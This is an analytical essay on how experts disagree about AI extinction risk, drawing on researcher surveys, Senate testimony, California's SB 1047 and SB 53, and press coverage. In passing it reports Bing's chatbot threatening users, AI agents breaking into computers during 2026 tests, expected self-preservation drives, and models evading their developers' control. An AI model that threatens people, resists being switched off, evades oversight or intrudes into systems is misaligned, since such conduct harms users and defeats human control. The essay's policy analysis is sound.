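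Now suppose the warning comes from an executive who would give it in 90% of cases, whether or not the danger is real, because fear is good for business. He warns in nine of the ten dangerous cases and 81 of the 90 safe ones, so nine of his 90 warnings are correct, which is still 10%. His warning gives the reader no reason to think the danger larger or smaller than before. The same applies to a denial from somebody who would deny the danger in any case. So even if Altman profits from fear and Ng from calm, that doesn't show whether extinction is likely.

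Statements deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interests. Marcus quotes Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. An employee who only wanted to sell shares would have had reason to leave that out.

Readers who can check the steps of an argument don't have to trust the person making it. The mathematics of the off-switch game would be just as sound if OpenAI had paid for it, and Ng's one-in-10-million calculation would still have its faults if he had no investments. Most legislators can't check either one, so they consider who is speaking, and financial interests matter more to them than to Russell or Ng.

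Motives also matter when an argument relies on facts that only a company can see. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users. Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Outsiders can understand an argument about such a system and still lack the evidence to judge its premises, because the company decides which results to release.

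## How divided experts are, and what visible disagreement does to public trust

People who can't check Russell's or Ng's argument can still ask how many experts agree with each. Most AI researchers seem to think extinction is unlikely but far from impossible, with estimates well above Ng's and well below those of the most alarmed endorsers. That conclusion is based on surveys that the great majority of researchers did not answer.

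### Fifteen signatures

At least 15 serving professors at Berkeley and Stanford signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction published in May 2023. The statement lists them with the posts they held when they signed.

| | Berkeley | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Anca Dragan, Jacob Steinhardt | Diyi Yang, Mehran Sahami |
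| Other fields | Will Fithian (statistics), Juliana Schroeder (management), Brent Mishler (biology) | Erik Brynjolfsson (economics), Stephen Luby (infectious diseases), Margaret Levi (political science), Steven Kivelson and Shamit Kachru (physics), Michal Kosinski (psychology) |
| Emeritus, not counted in the 15 | Christopher McKee | Martin Hellman, Jean-Claude Latombe, Michael Jacobs |

Russell and Song are the best known of the Berkeley group, and Brynjolfsson is the best known of the current Stanford professors. Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Russell, also signed, but as a Stanford education fellow rather than a professor.

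The two groups have different expertise. Four of Berkeley's seven work on AI, but the center classes only one of Stanford's eight, Yang, as an AI scientist. Most of the others in the Stanford group are experts in epidemics, physics or politics, and presumably relied on other people's judgment of AI. Yang and Brynjolfsson both hold posts at the institute Li co-founded.

The number of signatures is a poor guide to what either faculty thinks. The Center for AI Safety checked each signer's identity by email or through personal contact, but nobody had to give a probability. A missing signature is even harder to interpret, because the professor may disagree, may agree but dislike open letters, or may not have heard about the statement. Four Berkeley computer scientists signed, which would imply eight supporters if half of those who agreed signed, or 40 if only one in ten did.

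Opponents had no matching statement to sign, so they are even harder to count. Benjamin Recht, a Berkeley computer scientist, has criticised the AI safety movement on his blog, *arg min*. Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist, has proposed an alternative to the singularity called "multiplicity", in which varied groups of people and machines work together. Someone could take either position and still think the chance of extinction is more than negligible.

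A signature is more useful when the signer gives a reason. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Song's comment on that statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), cites her own tests, in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software, a claim other researchers can check.

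### What researchers answer when somebody asks

Surveys are useful because they put the same question to supporters and opponents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, and her colleagues. They received answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. Grace had signed the extinction statement herself, although the respondents gave their own answers.

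In one question, she asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so opinions varied widely. The lower half gave 5% or less and added at most 2.5 points to the mean, so the upper half must have averaged at least 27%.

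Grace's team used several versions of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the result as robust because the versions produced similar medians, 5% in every case but one, which produced 10%. The version with the 10% median covered only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI, which cannot be more likely than AI catastrophes of all kinds. Different people answered each version, but the higher median for the narrower question suggests that many respondents were giving a rough impression.

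Wording had an even larger effect on dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that respondents' median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, but more than 69 years later for the full automation of labour. A researcher thinking of the later date has a much better reason to agree with Ng's old argument for waiting.

The survey's biggest weakness is its low response rate. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. If we take the figure as 40%, the true share among everyone contacted could range from 6%, if none of the people who didn't reply agreed, to 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't rule them out.

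Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, was among those who ignored the invitation. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she guesses that the people who reply are more junior or keener to be heard. Grace's group had tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. In an earlier survey, nearly four times as many people ignored the invitation as answered it. That invitation mentioned progress in the field and a payment, according to AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers*. People learned that extinction was a topic only after they had started. Withholding the topic addresses the effect of strong feelings about extinction on who replies, but not Mitchell's point about seniority.

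Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' differing estimates of "P(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, seven of which bear on the professors' dispute. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

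| Statement | Agreed | Where the professors stand |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | Ng argued this in the 2010s |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | Ng agrees, as did Li in 2024 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | Li calls AI a tool |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | Russell disagrees |
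| Self-preservation drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | Russell agrees |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | Russell doubted it in 2022 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | Russell agrees, and Ng has asked for research on catastrophic scenarios |

The 77% who wanted researchers to be concerned and the 43% who thought the risks overstated add up to 120%. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample held both views. The two views are compatible, since an engineer can think newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want colleagues to work on it.

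Field found that respondents fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. The first group knew less about safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on.

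Some scepticism may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the argument. But Field recruited most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, and people who already fear a catastrophe have more reason to learn the vocabulary.

A much larger survey gave a calmer picture. Researchers at University College London (UCL) questioned 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. In Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 54% expected more benefits than risks, 33% expected the two to be about equal and only 9% expected more risks. The team also asked what worried people most about AI, and few named an existential threat, according to Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

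These answers are compatible with those in Grace's survey. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still expect AI to do more good than harm and name misinformation as the biggest worry. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, so the UCL result supports Li's ranking of the risks much more than Ng's estimate of the odds. That result also predates reasoning models and the break-ins of 2026.

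Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. That is a view about policy, which people might hold because of cyberattacks or job losses rather than extinction. Researchers were still using Grace's results as the human benchmark on extinction in November 2026, when *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared them with the answers of 241 language models to the same question.

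### Majority, minority or middle

Ng's estimate of one in 10 million is 500,000 times smaller than the median in Grace's survey. The two aren't strictly comparable, because he estimated the chance of an AI takeover that kills everyone within a century, while her question included permanent disempowerment and had no deadline. But those differences can hardly explain so large a gap, and his estimate probably represents a small minority. His complaint about exaggeration is much more widely shared, with 43% of Field's sample agreeing.

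In 2023, Li held that extinction deserved study but other harms were more urgent, a position close to the middle of the field. She moved away from the middle when she called extinction science fiction. Over a third of Field's respondents shared her belief that AI is a tool, at least as a prediction about future systems.

These surveys hardly test what Jordan and Gopnik believe. Respondents weren't asked whether a single superintelligent system is a sensible goal for engineers, or whether a large model is more like a library than a mind. The result closest to Gopnik's subject is that only 27% thought existing methods could produce AGI, which fits her doubts about scaling. But Russell had similar doubts, so this result doesn't distinguish people who reject the existential-risk view from those who endorse it.

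The most common view therefore seems to be that catastrophe has a low but real probability and that some technical work on it is worth supporting. This is closer to Russell's 2016 case for a modest investment in research than to the 2023 statement.

### The novice and two experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice should use to choose between two experts who contradict each other: the arguments the two offer, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their past records.

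The third and fourth are little help in this dispute, because both sides have excellent credentials and both have something to gain. Track records are better evidence in principle. Someone who knows no astronomy can still check whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted. But nobody could confirm a prediction of human extinction after it came true. Russell, Ng and Jordan also all misjudged what large models would be able to do.

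A novice can learn something from a debate by noticing who answers objections and who avoids them. Russell replied to the comparison with Mars in some detail, whereas Ng did not address the off switch in his 2023 letters. But a debater who is quick and confident can also look good while being wrong.

Counting heads is simpler, and Goldman explains how it can go wrong. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he tells them, their agreement adds nothing to his. More generally, suppose expert *X* has asserted a claim *H* and expert *Y* then agrees. The weight of *Y*'s agreement depends on the ratio

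P(*Y* agrees | *X* asserts *H*, *H* is true) ÷ P(*Y* agrees | *X* asserts *H*, *H* is false).

If *Y* would follow *X* either way, the ratio is 1 and the novice has learned nothing new.

As with the disinterested expert earlier, a warning from someone who is right 80% of the time raises a reader's estimate of the danger from 10% to 31%. A second warning from an equally reliable, independent expert raises it to 64%. If the second expert always repeats the first, the estimate stays at 31%. If the second expert copies the first half the time and otherwise judges independently, the chance of a second warning is 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it isn't. The second warning is then 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so the reader's estimate should rise to 40%.

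Disagreement between close colleagues is more informative than agreement. The expert who copies a colleague half the time can contradict that colleague only when thinking independently, so the expert's denial counts as much as a stranger's. Either denial would return the reader's estimate to 10%.

Dragan wrote the off-switch paper with Russell, so her signature beside his adds less independent evidence than a stranger's would. Stanford's physicists have no such tie to Russell, but any who signed because Hinton was worried only repeat Hinton's opinion. Language models are an extreme case because developers train them on much of the same text, so answers from 241 of them amount to far fewer than 241 independent opinions.

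Counting experts on each side also makes sense only if they are answering the same question. Of the four dissenters, only Ng bases his case mainly on the odds of extinction, so it would be a mistake to count all four as votes against Russell.

In *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024) recommend that judges look for agreement among scientists instead of assessing the experts. A legislator who tried this with AI would find wide agreement that researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously, but no agreement on how likely a catastrophe is.

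### One expert from each side

Most readers never see a survey and form their impression from a handful of quoted experts. In The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, three of five experts answered no. If only 30% of all experts would say no, a majority of a randomly chosen panel of five would still say no about one time in six. Yes-or-no answers also hide intermediate views, because a researcher who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably give either answer.

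Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested the effect of quoting experts on opposing sides. All participants saw an exact count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing issues on which experts largely agreed from issues on which they didn't. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

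Climate researchers have measured the effect of dissent more precisely. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), van der Linden, Leiserowitz, Rosenthal and colleagues told some of their 2,167 American participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. Those participants' estimates of scientific agreement rose by about 20 percentage points. Others read about a petition on which more than 31,000 people with science degrees had supposedly rejected that conclusion, and their estimates fell by about nine points. Among people who saw both messages, estimates barely changed.

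The petition's effect depended partly on readers accepting its signatures without question. A general warning that some groups try to mislead the public preserved about a third of the consensus message's effect, while a detailed explanation of what was wrong with the petition preserved about two-thirds.

Telling people that experts agree changes their estimate of expert agreement much more than it changes their own beliefs. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 68th. Belief in climate change rose by only 0.06 to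 0.10 standard deviations. The direct effect on support for public action was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

If people respond to AI in the same way, the professors' dissent could strongly affect whether the public thinks experts agree, but have little direct effect on what the public wants governments to do. The comparison is uncertain because participants in the climate experiments had been hearing about climate change for decades, and many had already chosen a side. People with less settled opinions about AI might change their views more.

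Climate science has a measured consensus, and the petition gave people a false impression of it. AI risk, by contrast, has no such consensus, so an article that quotes both Russell and Ng accurately shows that experts disagree, though it may leave readers unaware of the large group in between. Quoting only Hinton would also mislead readers, by making the field look more united than it is.

### A lecture at Harvard

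*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used a version of Grace's question to measure how the audience at a March 2026 lecture responded to arguments about extinction from AI. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, including that models trained on human writing may understand human values better than earlier designs would have.

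Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after. Their mean estimate of the risk, assuming companies faced little outside interference, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

This suggests that hearing objections does not necessarily cancel the effect of a warning, especially for newcomers. But Kestin was a moderator relaying other people's objections, not a rival expert who held them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and was already about ten times as worried as Grace's median researcher. There was no comparison group, and Soares was studying the effect of his own lecture. The two experts who became less worried are too few to support any conclusion.

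Polls show that the public has stayed concerned about AI through years of open disagreement among experts. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters in which 70% agreed with the extinction statement, though only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed the following year. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how Jacob Coxon's resignation brought researchers' extinction estimates to an audience of millions. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a subsequent poll, from September 2026, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

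The polls used different questions, so they don't establish a trend. They also can't show how worried people would have been if Ng, Jordan, Gopnik and Li had kept quiet. Nobody appears to have run the experiment needed to find out, which would show randomly chosen groups the same warning with a reply from one of the four, the same reply from an unknown expert, or no reply.

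## How the dissent was used in lawmaking and the press

Nobody has measured how the four professors affected public opinion, but lawmakers leave records of whom they invited, whom they quoted and what they decided. The people making a decision could have had access to a professor's dissent without citing it, or cited it without being persuaded by it. The dissent had an effect only if it changed a decision, which is the hardest thing to establish because the companies subject to the proposed rules were often making similar arguments.

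### The Senate forum of December 2023

In the autumn of 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine "AI Insight Forums", which had 165 guests, according to Fortune (2023). The eighth, on 6 December, was about long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". The U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 guests who gave statements. It lists Russell as a Berkeley professor, but Ng as the managing general partner of AI Fund, his investment business, with no mention of Stanford. Jordan, Gopnik and Li are not on the list.

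In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) asked the guests to avoid clumsy comparisons. He thought AI was neither as harmless as electricity nor, in most of its uses, as dangerous as nuclear power. This was awkward for both sides because Ng had compared AI to electricity in his written statement, and Russell had quoted the sentence that puts extinction from AI alongside nuclear war.

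Ng gave the senators his one-in-10-million estimate and accused large companies of using fear to keep out competitors, but he still wanted rules for applications, such as medical devices and loan software, though not for the models underneath. He compared a large model to a powerful electric motor. Somebody could put a two-horsepower or a 100-horsepower motor into a dangerous medical device or a bioweapons laboratory, so governments regulate the devices and the weapons. He also wanted stricter rules for applications with more users, because a chatbot with 100 million users can mislead far more people than a research project with 100.

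Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, wanted developers to prove to regulators that a system was safe before releasing it, as the makers of aircraft and medicines must. He admitted that "safe" was too vague, so he proposed starting with a few things that no system should ever do, including copying itself and breaking into other computers. Regulators would immediately take any system that did one of these things off the market. Every copy of an open-source model would have to contain code that let a regulator shut it down. During tests in 2026, AI agents did break into other computers.

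Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, asked for proof of safety even earlier, before developers had fully trained a dangerous system. He also defended using the computing power spent on training as a warning sign for regulators, a measure Ng had mocked, because nobody knows what an advanced system will be able to do until it is built. Ng's comparison with motors works well when the danger comes from the customer, but motors don't choose harmful actions themselves, as Bengio worried AI systems might.

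The senators therefore had access to Ng's scepticism, but they would have heard similar views without him. Casado (2023), a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, called "AI Doomerism" a threat in its own right in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* and complained that its supporters offered little or no data. Omaar (2023), representing a technology think tank, wrote in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* that it was misleading to claim that AI developers were playing God. Bourgon (2023) took the opposing view in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, arguing that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI.

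Attendees described a "clear divide" over the size of the risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Todd Young, one of the Republican hosts, told reporters that there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and that he wanted a way to measure them. Ng had recommended one in his statement, but Young did not mention him in the remarks the paper printed. Schumer ended the meeting with four points he thought everyone could agree on. One, in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), was that alignment research is "key to decreasing existential risk". The official conclusions therefore included the endorsers' vocabulary, which Ng had tried to keep out.

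In May 2024 the four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a policy roadmap. They recorded that participants at the eighth forum had "varied substantially in their level of concern" about catastrophe, but did not say who held which view. They asked Senate committees to define artificial general intelligence, estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and only then devise a policy. They also asked the committees to consider basing rules on what a system can do. This differed from the approaches of both Ng, who had wanted rules based on use, and Bengio, who had wanted them to start from computing power.

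Russell's demand for proof of safety became a request that the committees work out when to require testing before release. Ng and Li had more reason to be happy with the spending proposals, which included money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology and for the national research computing resource that Li had campaigned for.

The sceptics may have contributed to the cautious wording, since senators who have just heard experts disagree have good reason to ask for more study. But the working group also supported a strong national privacy law, which was not part of the debate about extinction, and that Congress did not pass one either. Congress's general difficulty in passing technology laws explains the lack of AI legislation at least as well as Ng's influence does.

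### SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener. It would have made companies run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Companies would also have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, thought the safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it.

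Russell supported the bill, and in August 2024 he signed a letter with Bengio, Hinton and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig calling it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Li opposed it the same month in an essay for Fortune. She argued that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models, and that the shutdown requirement would discourage companies from releasing open models, which university researchers depend on. She also complained that it did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Ng repeated the objection he had made to the Senate, that California was regulating a technology when it should regulate applications.

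Li's essay opposing SB 1047 was evidence about the bill but only weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because someone who thinks extinction fairly likely can still think a particular law is badly designed. Politicians still used her authority. On 16 August Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed the bill in a statement that presented Li as California's top AI academic and repeated her warning that it would stifle innovation. Pelosi had no expertise in AI and relied on Li much as the bill's supporters relied on Russell and Hinton.

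Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes a passage of his veto message in which he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a company was using a system in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. He did not name any professor on either side.

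Newsom's first two reasons closely resemble Ng's case against judging a model by its size, and his third resembles Li's argument. But he drew a different conclusion from Ng. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, one obvious remedy is to regulate the small ones too, which would have burdened the start-ups and open-source developers Ng wanted to protect. Newsom also wrote that he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he evidently considered the risk more serious than Ng did.

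There are several other explanations for the veto. Brice described an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry, and Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had asked Newsom to veto it. He also had the state's economy to think about. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), from Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in California. The bill's backers took this as proof that a state law would matter, and Newsom cited the same figure at the start of his veto message. On 17 September he had told a Salesforce conference that he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers. Li and Ng had raised the same concern, but so had Meta and Andreessen Horowitz.

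Newsom might well have vetoed the bill even if neither professor had written about it. Li made the veto easier to defend, because opponents could quote a Stanford scientist instead of a company that would save money if the bill failed. It is impossible to tell from what he wrote how much this mattered to him, but his next decision is better evidence.

### The report Li helped to lead

Crouse (2024), in *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, noted that Newsom announced alternative measures along with the veto. One was to ask three experts to help the state develop safeguards for advanced AI: Li, who had been a prominent opponent of the bill; Jennifer Chayes, dean of Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If dissent limited the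 endorsers' agenda anywhere, it most likely did so here.

The three leaders and their colleagues published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They wrote that they were uncertain whether people who speculate about the most extreme dangers are right, but that if those people are right, doing nothing now would be extremely harmful. They also argued that governments should not wait for harm to occur, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do. Russell had made a similar case to the Senate in 2023, writing that it was far better to prepare early than too late.

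The California report proposed milder remedies than his. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check those disclosures, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that companies report serious incidents. It did not call for proof of safety before release.

Wiener had introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, early in 2025. In July, a few weeks after the report appeared, he added transparency requirements and said he was following the report's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

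| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and send the attorney general a copy | Publish one and follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to turn off models they control | No such duty |
| Penalties | Tied to the cost of training | Up to $1 million per violation |

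Here the sequence of events suggests that the report affected the law. Newsom commissioned the report, Wiener rewrote his bill to match it, and Newsom signed the result. But companies would have resisted a weaker bill less in any case, and Anthropic endorsed this one. Nobody can say how much of the difference between the two columns is due to Li and her colleagues and how much to the industry.

The endorsers lost the ban on risky releases and the shutdown duty, but SB 53 does cover loss of control. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, and a report that Li co-led helped bring this into California law. A joint report need not express everything Li believes, and in 2026 she was still asking for "science, not science fiction." Still, the report moved towards the endorsers on whether to prepare for extreme risks, but away from them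 on how much to require.

### Whom reporters called after Coxon resigned

Constantin reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a post that reached 150 million views. Well-known researchers soon backed him. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, who now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

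Reporters looking for another view had plenty of academics to choose from:

- **NPR** turned to Thomas Dekeyser of the University of Southampton, in Rascoe (2026), in *Could AI kill us all?*.
- **CBS** interviewed Ng for a national programme that also featured Hinton and two other people worried about the risks, according to CBS News' *AI risks*. Its Pittsburgh station chose a Carnegie Mellon specialist in AI security, who thought the danger of AI going rogue was real but the dire warnings misplaced.
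- **Bloomberg** interviewed Ng.
- **Libération** interviewed Jordan, whom Cerf introduced as a Berkeley professor.

None of these interviews was with Gopnik or Li. CBS described Ng as a co-founder of Google's AI programme, much as the Senate had listed him under AI Fund. Ng's dissent was mainly presented to the public as the view of an industry figure, and only Jordan's was presented with a university affiliation.

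In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball wrote that the press had still been far too deferential. He thought journalists assumed that the people who build the technology must know best, and that a proper reply to those people would address the framing of the question more than the probabilities. Gopnik and Jordan had been replying that way for years, but an interviewer who asks only how likely extinction is will seldom hear it.

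The timing makes it unlikely that these interviews had any political effect. On 11 September, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reported that President Trump had said he had no concerns about extinction. Ng's Bloomberg interview came six days later and Jordan's in October. Trump could have known their older views, but he could also listen to sceptics in business. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, soon guaranteed a "0% chance" that AI would end the world, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Guarantees '0% Chance' AI Will End the World* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

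### Europe's law and the bills in Congress

The European Union had included a passage about loss of control in its AI Act two years before Coxon resigned. The passage is a recital, which explains a law's purpose and creates no duty by itself, but Constantin noted that the Act's obligations for the most powerful models were already in force. The dissenters had published their objections well before the EU adopted the Act with the passage still in it.

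In early December 2026, the newsletter Transformer counted three major AI proposals in Washington, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is close to what Russell had requested three years earlier. Ng had asked Congress not to regulate the models.

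The endorsers cannot take full credit for these bills, because the summer's break-ins gave legislators a reason to act that did not depend on any professor. The dissenters may still have an effect. If a committee replaced model approval with rules for particular applications and its members cited Ng in doing so, that would be some evidence of his influence, though AI companies would probably be asking for the same amendment.
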